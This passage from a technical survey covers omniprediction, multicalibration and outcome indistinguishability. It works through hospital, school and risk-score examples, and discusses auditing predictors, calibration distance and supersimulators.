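Calibrated multiaccuracy can take much less computation than multicalibration. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* gives an algorithm that alternates between correcting group averages and recalibrating, and both steps bring the scores closer to p*. If the learner that searches for errors finds functions with a correlation of at least 0.05, the algorithm needs at most on the order of 400 searches. The corresponding bound for multicalibration with a tolerance of 0.1 is about 16 million. In preliminary experiments with a range of common losses, the calibrated multiaccurate predictor always matched the best linear model trained for each loss, and sometimes beat it.

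Step 3 doesn't even need full calibration, because a user who acts at a threshold doesn't need each separate score to be right. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) replaces full calibration with a weaker condition and needs close to the smallest possible number of cases. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses a finite set of threshold tests to build a predictor that always gives the same patient the same score.

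### The best rule in the class may be a bad one

The class C is a fixed set of rules for turning a record into an action, such as all decision trees of depth five. For convex losses, multicalibration on C extends the omniprediction guarantee to weighted sums of a few functions from C, but not to rules that compare a function from C with a cutoff. If a better rule lies outside the class, omniprediction doesn't require the predictor to match it.

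Casacuberta and colleagues give an example in which no group in the class helps predict the outcome. To adapt it to the hospital, suppose that patients answer ten yes-or-no questions, that every pattern of answers is equally common, and that a patient is ill exactly when the number of yes answers is odd. Half of the patients are ill, and any nine answers give no information about whether a patient is ill. A predictor that gives everyone a score of 1/2 is therefore perfectly multicalibrated on all groups defined by nine or fewer answers. A hospital that acts on this score gives aspirin to everyone, for a loss of 500 per 1,000 patients, and catheterizes nobody, for a loss of 2,000. No rule that ignores one of the questions does better, but a nurse who counted the yes answers would have no loss.

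Comparing the predictor with every possible rule can't solve this. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) shows that omniprediction with no restriction on the rules amounts to estimating p* itself, which generally takes far too much data.

An omnipredictor can also be badly wrong on average. If the predictor in the same example instead gives ill patients a score of 1 and the rest 1/2, its average score is 0.75, although only half of the patients are ill. It is still an omnipredictor, because moving a score towards the true probability never raises any user's expected loss. For someone who acts at a threshold, the move either leaves the decision unchanged or corrects it. Casacuberta and colleagues use this argument to prove that omniprediction does not require calibration or multiaccuracy.

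For a hospital, omniprediction alone guarantees good treatment decisions but not accurate budgets. The changed predictor leads to good treatment decisions, but a manager who added up its scores would prepare for 750 ill patients per 1,000 instead of 500. Loss OI rules this out because it requires a user's loss on real outcomes to match the loss that the scores imply.

### A different rule for each score

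Omniprediction compares acting on the score with applying a single rule to everyone. A doctor who sees both the score and the patient's record might do better by using different rules for different scores.

This happens with the two-score predictor from earlier, which is calibrated overall and right on average at clinics A and B, but not calibrated within them. Of the 100 patients with a score of 0.5, 25 attend clinic A, where 20 of them are ill, and 75 attend clinic B, where 30 are ill. Since 0.5 is below the catheterization threshold of 0.6, the doctor treats none of them, for a loss of 200. Treating the 25 from clinic A would have reduced the loss to 150. But treating everyone from clinic A, whatever their score, gives a loss of 640 across all 200 patients, compared with 240 for treating nobody. The omniprediction guarantee therefore holds, even though the doctor could do better by using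 the clinic along with the score.

Swap omniprediction removes this gap. It requires the predictor to do about as well as the competitor even when the competitor can choose a different rule and a different loss for each score. According to *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (2023), this stronger property is equivalent to a swap version of multicalibration, which Casacuberta and colleagues describe as essentially the same as the standard one. So if the clinics are among the groups, a doctor with a multicalibrated predictor has little to gain from also looking at the clinic, whatever the score.

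### Calibrating only for the decisions

Calibration at every score is hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes, but a user choosing between two treatments has only two possible actions. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposed decision calibration, which requires the forecasts to be right on average among the cases that lead to the same action. The data and computation needed then depend on the number of actions rather than the number of different forecasts.

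In the first example, the 500 patients who get aspirin have scores that add up to 250, and 250 of them are ill. Suppose instead that 40% of the patients with a score of 0.3 are ill, and 65% of those with a score of 0.8. The number of ill patients is still 250, so the predictor is decision-calibrated for aspirin even though both scores are wrong. It fails the check for catheterization, because the scores of the 200 patients at 0.8 add up to 160, but only 130 of them are ill.

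Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) ask in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* how a cautious user should act on forecasts like these. The user knows which calibration checks the forecasts pass, and picks the decision rule that does best in the worst possible world where they would pass. If the forecasts are decision-calibrated for her problem, that rule is to act as if they were correct.

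Acting on the forecast has the same expected value in all of these worlds, since the average outcome for each action is fixed. In one of the worlds all forecasts are exactly right, and no other rule based on the forecasts does better there. So no other such rule can have a higher worst-case expected value than acting on the forecast. The argument assumes that the user cares only about expected value and has a finite number of actions. One set of forecasts can serve many users if it passes the checks for all of them.

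When the guarantees are weaker, a cautious hospital uses less of the forecast's detail. If it knows only that the scores are right on average, it ignores individual scores and acts on the overall rate of 27.5%, giving aspirin to everyone and catheterizing nobody. If it also knows that the average is right within each of several score ranges, it should act on the average for the patient's range.

Kiyani and colleagues also tested a kind of partial calibration that many models have without extra work. When a neural network with a linear last layer minimizes squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. They trained such networks to forecast bike rentals and house prices, and compared a user who trusts the forecasts with a cautious one. On ordinary test data, the cautious user had lower average utility, 0.463 versus 0.474 for bikes and 0.207 versus 0.216 for houses. When they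 altered the outcomes to hurt the trusting user as much as possible, while keeping the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts, the cautious user had higher average utility, 0.412 versus 0.393 for bikes and 0.166 versus 0.155 for houses.

Decision calibration gives no guarantee about rules that use the rest of the record, though. A predictor that assigns everyone the overall rate is decision-calibrated for every user, so a user who wants to match the best rule in a class also needs something like multiaccuracy.

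### Constraints, nonlinear losses and many groups

*Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) extends these guarantees to users who must also meet constraints over time, such as a hospital that has to keep its use of beds within capacity over the year while it minimizes costs. The forecasts are made one at a time and, besides being decision calibrated, must be right on average over the cases where they imply that a given action would break a constraint. Together, the two conditions limit the constraint violations and excess loss of every user in a stated collection.

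The loss may also not be linear in the outcome. If a hospital pays overtime only for stays beyond five days, an accurate forecast of the average stay isn't enough to work out the cost. One can instead forecast several features of the outcome, such as the chance of a stay longer than five days, and write the loss as a weighted sum of them, but a rich family of losses may need many features. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) proves that if users always take the exact best action, the number of cases needed just to check decision calibration grows with the number of features, even with two actions. This dependence disappears if users switch gradually between actions that are almost equally good.

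Methods for forecasting one case at a time now also handle a wider range of losses. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) credits two recent papers with methods for any finite list of bounded losses, convex or not. Over T cases, the total loss exceeds that of the best rule by roughly √(T · log(number of rules × number of losses)). With a million cases, a million rules and a thousand losses, the excess is about 0.005 per case, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

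Different groups can also have different losses. A treatment may carry different risks for older patients, and a hospital may want its decisions for them to be as good as those of the best rule for that group. Gopalan and colleagues showed that multicalibration on every combination of a group and a rule is enough for this, and *Panprediction* (2025) studies the general problem of using one predictor for many losses and many groups.

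A much simpler method may be enough for a hospital that already has a reasonable score. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves that the classical algorithm for isotonic regression gives an omnipredictor for the class of all nondecreasing functions of the old score, so users with different loss functions can share the same recalibrated score. A rule that uses the patient's symptoms might still do better, because the class contains only transformations of the old score.

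### Decisions that change the outcome

In the heart example, the patient is already ill or healthy when the doctor decides, but many predictions concern something that the decision can still influence. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) discusses early warning systems that schools use to find pupils who may not graduate. If a school helps a pupil with a low score and the pupil graduates, the prediction looks wrong even though it served its purpose.

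Ordinary multicalibration doesn't make a predictor safe for decisions that change how people are treated. Suppose that a school has always tutored pupils who miss many classes, and that 80% of them graduate. A score of 0.8 for these pupils is calibrated and may pass every test on past data. If the school then concludes that they don't need tutoring, many of them may fail, because the score estimated their chance of graduating with tutoring and the school treated it as their chance without tutoring. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which is about using interventions to detect such effects, notes that even an accurate model can cause harm in health care for this reason.

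Kim and Perdomo let the true probability p*(x, d) depend on the decision d as well as on the record x, and call this outcome performativity. The predictor must then give a score for every possible decision, such as 0.7 with tutoring and 0.3 without. A user with a given loss picks the decision with the lowest expected loss according to these scores. For the proof of omniprediction to work, the predictor has to pass two sets of tests:

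- For each loss and each rule in C, the average loss if everyone's decision followed that rule must be about the same on real and simulated outcomes.
- For each loss, the same must hold if everyone's decision followed the predictor's own scores.

As before, acting on the scores is optimal on simulated outcomes, so it is nearly as good as the best rule in C on real ones. The comparison accounts for the different outcomes each rule would produce. The guarantee can cover users with opposite aims at once. Kim and Perdomo prove that a predictor of moderate size always exists for bounded losses, however complicated Nature is.

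The main example shows why a standard model can fail. Put in terms of a school, suppose tutoring raises the graduation rate from 30% to 70% for one half of the pupils and lowers it from 70% to 30% for the other half. If the school tutors pupils at random, the graduation rate is 50% in each half, and also 50% among both tutored and untutored pupils. A logistic regression with one term for the type of pupil and one for tutoring then predicts 50% for everybody. The first set of tests detects the error, because tutoring only the pupils who benefit gives a 70% graduation rate in reality but 50% in the simulation.

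To run these tests, the school needs data from decisions made at random, as in a clinical trial. It can then estimate what any rule would achieve from the pupils whose random assignment matched the rule, without trying each one out. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn such predictors from ordinary records, where teachers chose who got help, perhaps for reasons the records don't show.

The user also has to choose the loss with more care. Suppose a pupil is certain not to graduate without tutoring and has a 60% chance of graduating with it. A loss that counts only forecasting errors favours no tutoring, because the forecast is then sure to be right, while a loss that counts failures to graduate favours tutoring.

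Outcome performativity covers a decision's effect on the outcome of the person it is about, but not its effect on which people come up for a decision. A lender's decisions can change the mix of applicants, for example if people alter their applications to get a better score. Kim and Perdomo can extend the guarantee to other mixes of people listed before training. The bound on the predictor's size grows with the square of the largest reweighting, so allowing some kinds of applicant to become ten times as common multiplies the bound by 100. A loan broker who looks for applicants the predictor scores too highly once it is in use may produce a mix that wasn't on the list.

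## How does the guarantee change when testers can inspect the predictor?

Testers who can query a predictor or read its code can catch errors that they would miss if they saw only past cases and their scores. Predictors that pass these stronger tests exist for every Nature, but for some Natures they must be far larger than any of the tests.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the stronger tests with a medical board that must distinguish real patient outcomes from simulated ones. In query-access OI, the board can submit any record to the predictor and see its score, even if the patient isn't in the files or doesn't exist. In code-access OI, the board receives the predictor's full code.

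### What a query can reveal

An invented patient has no outcome, so a query about one can't directly show that a score is wrong. Queries help because the board can use the answers to judge what to expect for the patient whose file it has.

Suppose a child has a certain condition exactly when one parent has it and the other doesn't. Each child's file includes both parents' genomes, but working out from a genome whether an adult has the condition takes more computing power than the board has. A predictor gets every adult right and gives every child a score of 1/2. The board can submit the parents' genomes to the predictor, check the child's outcome against the two scores, and output 1 if it fits the rule. Every real outcome fits, but only half of the simulated ones do, so the predictor fails the test. Without queries, the board would have to work out the parents' conditions itself.

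Inspecting the predictor gives testers more power only if they can choose their questions after seeing the case they must judge. Dwork and colleagues consider a tester who may question the predictor for as long as they like, but must then record their findings in a fixed number of bits and give up access before the cases arrive. They call this a "lunchtime attack", a term from cryptography for an intruder using a machine while its owner is out. For any set of notes, there is a sample-access test of the same size with those notes built in, so a predictor that passes all sample-access tests of that size also passes the lunchtime tester.

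### Building a predictor that its own tests depend on

The audit-and-update algorithm seems to fail when testers can inspect the predictor. It has to run the tests to build the predictor, but the tests have to query a predictor that isn't finished yet.

When tests can query the predictor, the auditor answers their queries with the current predictor p. It runs every test this way in each round, and the algorithm corrects p as before. The proof that a correction brings the scores closer to p* allows any values of −1, 0 and 1 for d(x), the difference between the test's outputs for the two outcomes, so it still holds when those values depend on p.

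A correction changes the predictor's answers to later queries, so the new predictor may fail a test that the old one passed. The limit of 1/ε² rounds still holds because it depends on the predictor's mean squared distance from p*, not on how many tests it passes. When the algorithm stops, the final predictor has passed the tests while answering their queries itself, as the definition requires.

### Copies inside copies

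Although the number of rounds is the same, the predictor grows much faster. Each correction still runs a test twice. In sample-access OI, a test needs only the score of the case itself, so both runs can share the output of the old predictor. With queries, a test asks about other cases, and each answer needs its own copy of the old predictor. If the test has s gates and makes q queries, the new predictor contains 2q copies of the old one to answer them, plus one to supply the old score:

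new size ≈ 2s + (2q + 1) × old size.

Suppose each test has a million gates and makes ten queries to the predictor. The starting predictor is a constant and needs almost no gates, so the first correction gives a predictor of 2 million gates. The second gives 44 million, the third 926 million and the fourth 19 billion. For tests with s gates and q queries, the bound after 1/ε² rounds is s · q^O(1/ε²).

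| Tolerance | Corrections at most | Size, sample access | Size, ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 million | 19 billion |
| 0.25 | 16 | 32 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 200 million | 1.7 × 10^137 |

The last figure is far beyond any physical computer. It improves on a table of the score for every possible record only when records are longer than about 450 bits. But the theorem does establish that the size doesn't depend on how complicated Nature is. For long records and a fixed tolerance, the bound grows as a fixed power of the record length if the size of the tests does too.

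For code access, the outcome depends on how much of the code the tests can process. A test with a fixed number of gates can't even read a predictor that is much larger than itself, so Dwork and colleagues let the size of the tests grow with the length n of the code. They work out three cases:

- If tests grow more slowly than the code, for example like √n, the predictor stays moderate. Its size is at most of order s/ε⁴, compared with s/ε² for sample access.
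- If tests grow slightly faster than the code, they can run the predictor a few times. The bound is then similar to the one for queries, with some extra factors for decoding.
- If tests can grow like a fixed power of n, the bound is d^(2^O(1/ε²)), where d is the length of a record.

The last bound has two exponentials because every correction raises the predictor's size to a power. Suppose the predictor starts with 1,000 gates and the tests' size is always the square of the predictor's. The predictor then has about 10^6 gates after one correction, 10^12 after two and 10^24 after three. After 100 corrections, the number of gates has about 4 × 10^30 digits. Even so, the finished predictor passes tests much larger than itself, which makes it a kind of supersimulator.

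### A chain of cheap tests

Dwork and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this growth altogether, provided that certain problems are as hard as they seem. They construct a Nature for which any predictor that passes a few easily computed query tests must carry out a huge computation.

The cases come in k kinds. For kind j the outcome is f_j(x), where f_1 is easy to compute and each later function is harder than the one before. There is one test for each kind. The test for kind 1 computes f_1 and outputs 1 if the outcome agrees. The test for kind 2 doesn't have enough computing power to compute f_2 directly, but f_2 is easy to compute given access to values of f_1. So the test queries the predictor on cases of kind 1 and uses the answers to check the outcome. The test for kind 3 queries the predictor on cases of kind 2, and so on.

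A predictor that passes the test for kind 1 must be right about f_1. The next test can then use the predictor's answers to compute f_2 correctly, so the predictor must be right about f_2 as well. The same argument applies to each function up to f_k. Each test computes only one step, but a predictor that passes all of them must be able to compute f_k, the hardest function.

Dwork and colleagues use functions that count the cliques in a network, which are groups of people who all know each other. To count cliques of three, one can count the pairs of people who know each other among each member's friends, add up the results and divide by three, because each clique is counted once for each of its members. In a network of four people who all know each other, each person's three friends form three such pairs, so the total is 12 and there are four cliques of three. The test for kind j can count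 cliques of j people by asking how many cliques of j − 1 there are among each member's friends, adding the answers and dividing by j. In a network of d people, this takes d questions and about d³ steps.

The full proof has to deal with three complications.

1. Outcomes must be 0 or 1, while a clique count is a large number. Each record therefore also contains a random selection of the count's binary digits, and the outcome is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. A test can reconstruct the whole count by asking about different selections.
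2. The predictor may be wrong about a few networks, and these could be exactly the ones that a test asks about. The tests therefore use a method by Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum, which replaces a question about one particular network with questions about random ones. A predictor that is right about most random networks then yields the right answer for the particular one, with high probability.
3. Small errors could add up along the chain. The tolerance of 1/(100k) prevents this. Each kind makes up 1/k of all cases, so within a kind the test's rate of outputting 1 can differ by at most 0.01 between real and simulated outcomes. The rate is at least 0.99 for real outcomes and hence at least 0.98 for simulated ones. From this it follows that fewer than 6% of the scores are on the wrong side of 1/2, which is few enough for the next test to work just as well.

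### What the lower bounds assume

The first version of the theorem assumes that there is no shortcut for counting large cliques. Checking every group of k people in a network of d takes about d^k steps. Faster methods exist, but the assumption is that even a randomised algorithm needs about d^(αk) steps, for some fixed α above 0. If so, there is a Nature and a set of k tests, each taking about d³ steps, such that no predictor that runs in noticeably less than d^(αk) steps passes them all with a tolerance of 1/(100k). (Here d is the number of people, and a record has about d² bits, one for each pair.)

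For example, if α is 1/2 and the tests concern cliques of up to 20 people in a network of 1,000, each test takes about 10^9 steps, but the predictor needs about 10^30. For a tolerance of ε, the predictor's running time must be at least d to a power proportional to 1/ε, while the construction with nested copies takes time d to a power proportional to 1/ε². Some exponential dependence on 1/ε is therefore unavoidable, although the two bounds don't match.

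Dwork and colleagues supported the assumption with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables can be true takes time exponential in n. A clique algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than k would have refuted this conjecture. The assumption has since lost this support because, according to *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists it among several hardness hypotheses refuted with the help of AI.

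A fast clique algorithm would refute the hypothesis, but refuting the hypothesis doesn't provide a fast clique algorithm, so the clique assumption has not been refuted. Small improvements don't threaten it either. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts cliques of size k in hypergraphs, where connections join k − 1 vertices at a time, with an exponent slightly below k. Dwork and colleagues need only an exponent that grows in proportion to k, for ordinary networks, so an algorithm would have to run in something like d^√k steps to undermine their theorem. Still, the assumption now rests mainly on nobody having found such an algorithm, which is weaker evidence than it was before a series of similar conjectures were refuted within weeks.

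The second version of the theorem uses a safer assumption, that BPP is not equal to PSPACE. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, such as working out who wins a long game between two perfect players. Under this assumption, there is a Nature and a polynomial number of polynomial-time tests such that no polynomial-time predictor passes all of them.

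This version's conclusion is weaker in two ways. The tolerance has to shrink as records get longer, whereas in the clique version it stays fixed for a given k. Computing the outcomes also takes exponential time, so no efficient process can simulate this Nature. In the clique version, an ordinary computer can simulate Nature for any fixed k, though more slowly than it can run the tests.

### Why auditors should be able to ask questions

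Courts in the United States use programs that score defendants' risk of reoffending, and people disagree about what outside auditors should be allowed to see. Dwork and colleagues use the theorems above to argue that auditors need at least query access, and that a list of past predictions isn't enough.

With the numbers from the clique example, where s is 10^9 and ε is 1/2,000, the earlier size bound gives a predictor of about 4 × 10^15 gates, ignoring constants, that passes all sample-access tests of size s. A predictor that passes the query tests needs about 10^30 gates, if the assumption about clique counting also holds for circuits. The smaller predictor must therefore fail at least one query test, even though it passes every test of the same size that uses only cases and scores. An auditor who is given only past predictions would need vastly more computing power to detect the error than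 an auditor with query access.

The result shows that such errors can exist, but gives little indication of how common they are. We have no reason to think that reoffending works like counting cliques. The auditor in the proof also knows how the outcomes for different cases are related, just as the medical board knew the rule of inheritance. An auditor of a real risk score rarely knows anything that exact. Even a simple consistency check, such as resubmitting a defendant's record with a different postcode, can count as evidence of an error only if the auditor also knows something about how outcomes depend on postcodes.

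The lunchtime result matters for how access is arranged. An agency that can query a predictor for a week, but examines actual cases only after its access ends, has no more power in principle than one with a large enough class of sample-access tests. In practice, the week of queries might still help it find a test that the predictor fails, because searching a large class for such a test can be infeasible.

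### Measuring how far a predictor is from calibrated

An outsider may want more information than a single failed test provides. For example, a hospital that buys a predictor would like to know how badly calibrated it is and whether a small adjustment would fix it.

One natural measure is the distance from calibration, which Jarosław Błasiok, Parikshit Gopalan, Lunjia Hu and Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2023. It is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the predictor perfectly calibrated. This measure handles nearly equal scores well: the earlier predictor with scores of 0.2999 and 0.3001 had an expected calibration error of 0.0999, but its distance from calibration is at most 0.0001.

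*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) proves that computing the calibration distance exactly is NP-hard, even for someone who knows the true probability of every case. Every perfectly calibrated predictor comes from dividing the cases into sets and assigning each set its true outcome rate, so finding the nearest one means searching over all possible divisions. Qiao also gives an algorithm that computes the distance to within ε. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows like 1/ε.

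Estimating the distance from a sample of cases is a different problem, and the obstacle is the old question of whether individual outcomes are random. Suppose a population has very many kinds of record, half with a score of 0.4 and half with 0.6, and half of the patients with each score are ill.

- If every patient's true probability is 1/2, any set of patients has a rate of 1/2. The only perfectly calibrated predictor gives everyone 0.5, so the distance is 0.1.
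- If each kind of record is either always ill or always healthy, there is a much closer one. Out of 600 patients with a score of 0.4, keep the 300 healthy ones and 200 of the ill ones, who have a rate of exactly 0.4. Do the reverse for 600 patients with a score of 0.6. That leaves 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, who get 0.5. Only 200 of the 1,200 scores move, each by 0.1, so the distance is at most 0.017.

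If the records give no hint of who is ill, we can't tell these two populations apart from a sample until the same kind of record turns up twice. With N kinds of record, that takes about √N cases. Qiao proves that, in general, the number of cases has to grow at least as fast as √N/ε. For a trillion kinds and a tolerance ε of 0.1, that is ten million cases, and for records as detailed as genomes, no feasible sample is large enough. About 1/ε³ cases are enough, whatever N is, to ensure that the estimate isn't too high by more than ε, but the estimate may still be far too low.

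### Distance from multicalibration

With several groups, even an unlimited number of cases may not be enough. Derhake, Devic and colleagues, in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, prove this with three equally common kinds of case and two overlapping groups:

| | Group | True probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | First | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Kind 2 | Both | 0.2 | 0.5 |
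| Kind 3 | Second | 0.8 + α | 0.5 |

If α is 0, both groups have an average of 0.5, and the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated. If α is tiny but positive, a predictor calibrated on the first group gives its two kinds either their true probabilities or 0.5 each. A predictor calibrated on the second group gives its two kinds either their true probabilities or 0.5 + α/2 each. Since kind 2 is in both groups and can have only one score, the only predictor calibrated on both groups is p*. The original predictor's distance from multicalibration therefore jumps from 0 to more than 0.3.

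No finite sample can rule out every tiny α, so no auditor can reliably tell whether the distance is 0 or above 0.3, even with unlimited queries to the predictor. The same is true of the corresponding distances for calibrated multiaccuracy and low-degree multicalibration.

For most purposes, a predictor that is off by α/2 on one group is as good as perfect, so the example is more of a problem for this measure than for multicalibration. A simpler measure multiplies the distance from calibration on each group by the group's share of the population and reports the largest result. With α = 0.01, this gives about 0.003. It changes smoothly with Nature's probabilities, but it doesn't measure how much work the hospital would need to do to repair the predictor. Derhake and colleagues give an example where a predictor has a small error ε by this measure, but every predictor with an error of at most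 ε/2 is a constant distance away. An engineer who made small adjustments to the scores and kept only those that helped would get stuck there.

They fix the stricter measure by smoothing out its jumps, and prove that the smoothed version equals the distance to the nearest predictor that is multicalibrated on the groups and all their intersections. In the example, kind 2 is the intersection of the two groups, so a predictor that meets this condition must give it a score of 0.2. The distance is then about 0.3 whether or not α is 0. The drawback is that this measure puts the constant predictor far from ideal even when it is perfectly calibrated on both of the requested groups.

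It also needs a lot of data if there are many groups. With ten groups, an auditor can examine every combination of group memberships. Thirty groups can produce about a billion combinations, most of which never appear in a realistic sample, and Derhake and colleagues show that in general the number of cases needed grows faster than any polynomial in the number of groups.

### Learning can be easier than checking

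The usual multicalibration error, the worst group's calibration error weighted by the group's size, avoids these jumps, and an outsider can estimate it from a reasonable number of cases. According to Okoroafor, about (D + m)/ε² cases are enough to estimate it to within ε for a predictor with m different scores and a class of groups with VC dimension D. With m = 20, D = 400 and ε = 0.05, that is 168,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms.

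The difficulty is the computation. Suppose the auditor has an ERM oracle, the fitting routine that Okoroafor's learning algorithm uses. For each score, the auditor has to choose whether to look for a group where the score is too high or one where it is too low. With m scores there are 2^m combinations of choices, and the routine has to run for each, which means about a million runs for 20 scores and 10^30 for 100. Okoroafor proves that no efficient method avoids this in general, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. For some classes, even approximating the error to within a certain constant factor is too hard, although the fitting routine itself is fast.

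The proof uses the well-known hard problem of splitting a network's members into two camps so that as many friendships as possible run between the camps. It represents each member as a score, and the member's camp determines whether to look for overestimates or underestimates at that score. The worst group then contains the friendships that run between the camps, so anyone who could estimate the error could also find out how good the best split is.

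Yet the same routine is enough for learning a good predictor, because a learner needs only a rough estimate of the error. Fewer than 4m runs of the routine give an estimate that may be too low by a factor of up to √m, but not much too high. For 20 scores, an estimate of 0.02 means the true error is between about 0.02 and 0.09. A learner who wants to be sure of an error below 0.05 can keep improving the predictor until the estimate is about 0.01. An auditor can't change the predictor, so if the estimate is 0.02, the auditor can't tell whether the true error is below 0.05.

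The auditor can instead measure the swap error, a stricter standard that allows a different worst group for every score. The routine can then handle each score separately, and 2m runs are enough, but it needs more data, about mD/ε² cases, or 3.2 million with the numbers above. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error and can exceed it by a factor as large as the number of scores, so a low value proves that the predictor is good, but a high value doesn't prove that it is bad. To prove that, the auditor has to find a single group on which the error is too large, which anyone with fresh cases can then confirm.

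## Can a predictor pass tests more complex than itself?

For every Nature, some predictors pass tests far larger than themselves. However, nobody can choose the size of such a predictor in advance, and its scores may be far from the true probabilities. The audit-and-update algorithm instead produces a predictor larger than the tests it passes, because every correction contains a copy of a test. For years this looked unavoidable, and proofs in complexity theory seemed to confirm it.

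### The regularity lemma

The basic result is almost a decade older than multicalibration. In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008) proved that every function from records to numbers between 0 and 1 has a simple imitation, called a simulator, however hard the function itself is to compute. If the tests are all circuits of up to s gates, the simulator has on the order of s/ε² gates, so for a fixed tolerance ε it is only a constant factor larger than the largest tests.

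If the function is p*, the simulator is a predictor that satisfies no-access OI. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that the lemma's condition is exactly multiaccuracy. Earlier researchers asked how small a simulator can be, and fairness researchers also asked how to learn one from data.

The name comes from graph theory. In a school with 1,000 pupils, each of the 499,500 pairs of pupils can be treated as a case, with outcome 1 if the two are friends. A test picks two separate groups and outputs 1 for each pair of friends with one member in each group. The lemma gives a simple rule that assigns every pair a probability of friendship. With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule predicts the number of friendships between any two separate groups to within about 5,000. Its complexity depends only on the tolerance, not on the size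 of the school or the pattern of friendships. Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan had already proved this for graphs, as a weaker version of a lemma by Endre Szemerédi.

Trevisan and colleagues stress that a simulator can be wrong about many cases, because the lemma only ensures that no test in the class can distinguish the cases the simulator scores too high from those it scores too low. In the published version they add that, if the function being simulated is yes-or-no, every member of the class has at least about half the simulator's average error. For example, the predictor that gives every ticket in the secret-key lottery a 1/2 chance is off by 1/2 on average. If it passes every test in a class, every function in that class is off by at least about 1/4 on average.

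### What multicalibration adds

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan use a partition to describe what multicalibration adds to multiaccuracy. Grouping cases by score gives on the order of 1/ε pieces, and a small circuit can compute which piece a case belongs to. Within each piece that isn't too small, no test in the class can reliably distinguish the real outcomes from tosses of a single biased coin.

Older proofs also cut the cases into pieces, but each new test could split every existing piece in two, so 20 tests could produce about a million pieces. Multicalibration algorithms keep the number small by also merging pieces. For example, if they round scores to tenths, at most 11 pieces remain.

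The partition leads to stronger theorems. Suppose one piece contains 1,000 patients, of whom 300 are ill, and each patient's record determines, in some complicated way, whether they are ill. Then there is a set of about 600 of these patients, roughly half of them ill, for whom no function in the class guesses noticeably better than a coin toss. The original result of this kind, Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 hardcore lemma, gives one such set in the whole population and assumes that the function from record to illness is hard to compute. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan prove a version that drops this assumption and gives such a set in every large piece.

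The complexity of a multicalibrated predictor and the amount of data it needs both grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, while the complexity of the regularity lemma's simulators grows only polynomially. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) proves a lemma that interpolates between the two.

### Why the simulator seemed to need more gates than the tests

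Trevisan and colleagues proved that a simulator of one fixed polynomial size cannot, in general, fool tests of every polynomial size.

Their simplest counterexample is like the secret-key lottery, with a key too long for a circuit of s gates to contain. Describing such a circuit takes on the order of s log s bits. The operator chooses a random polynomial with about that many coefficients as the key, and one bit of its value at the ticket number decides whether the ticket wins. The results of any s log s tickets are then like independent coin tosses. The chance that a given circuit matches the results of noticeably more than half the tickets is so small that its sum over all circuits of s gates is below 1. So for some polynomial, no circuit of s gates matches noticeably more than half the results.

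For this lottery, outcomes simulated by any predictor with s gates match the real results for at most about 55% of the tickets. A test that contains the polynomial can output 1 whenever an outcome agrees with it. The test always outputs 1 on real outcomes, so its advantage is at least about 0.45. If ticket numbers have n bits, the test needs only about n times s gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. A predictor with a million gates can therefore fail a test that is a few thousand times larger.

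Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, found a second obstacle, which applies to black-box simulators, meaning those that run the tests without using anything about how they work inside. The audit-and-update algorithm builds predictors of this kind. Under a mild further restriction, a black-box simulator must be more complex than the tests by a factor of at least order 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a black-box simulator of a billion gates could be expected to fool only tests of up to about ten million gates, ignoring constants.

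### Letting the class of tests grow

In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) avoid both obstacles. They call a simulator that fools tests larger than itself a supersimulator, and they note that Dwork and colleagues' construction for code-access OI already contained the idea.

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026) gives a version in which records are random strings of n bits and the target is any yes-or-no function of the record. For every such target, every tolerance ε and every exponent k, there is a size s between n and n^(k^O(1/ε²)) and a predictor of at most s gates that passes all tests of up to s^k gates.

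The proof uses the audit-and-update algorithm, except that the class of tests depends on the current predictor's size instead of being fixed at the start. When the predictor has s gates, the auditor searches all tests of up to G(s) gates, where G is a growth function. For the theorem above, G(s) = s^k.

With k equal to 2, a predictor of 1,000 gates is checked against tests of up to a million gates, which is the squared growth from the last section. If no test has an advantage above ε, the predictor has passed them all and the algorithm stops. Otherwise the algorithm corrects the scores using a test whose advantage exceeded ε, and the auditor searches a larger class of tests in the next round.

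The squared distance from the target again limits the number of corrections, however large the tests become. Every case starts with a score of 1/2 and the target is always 0 or 1, so the mean squared distance starts at 1/4. Each correction lowers it by at least ¾ε², after a small allowance for rounding, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 when the tolerance ε is 0.1.

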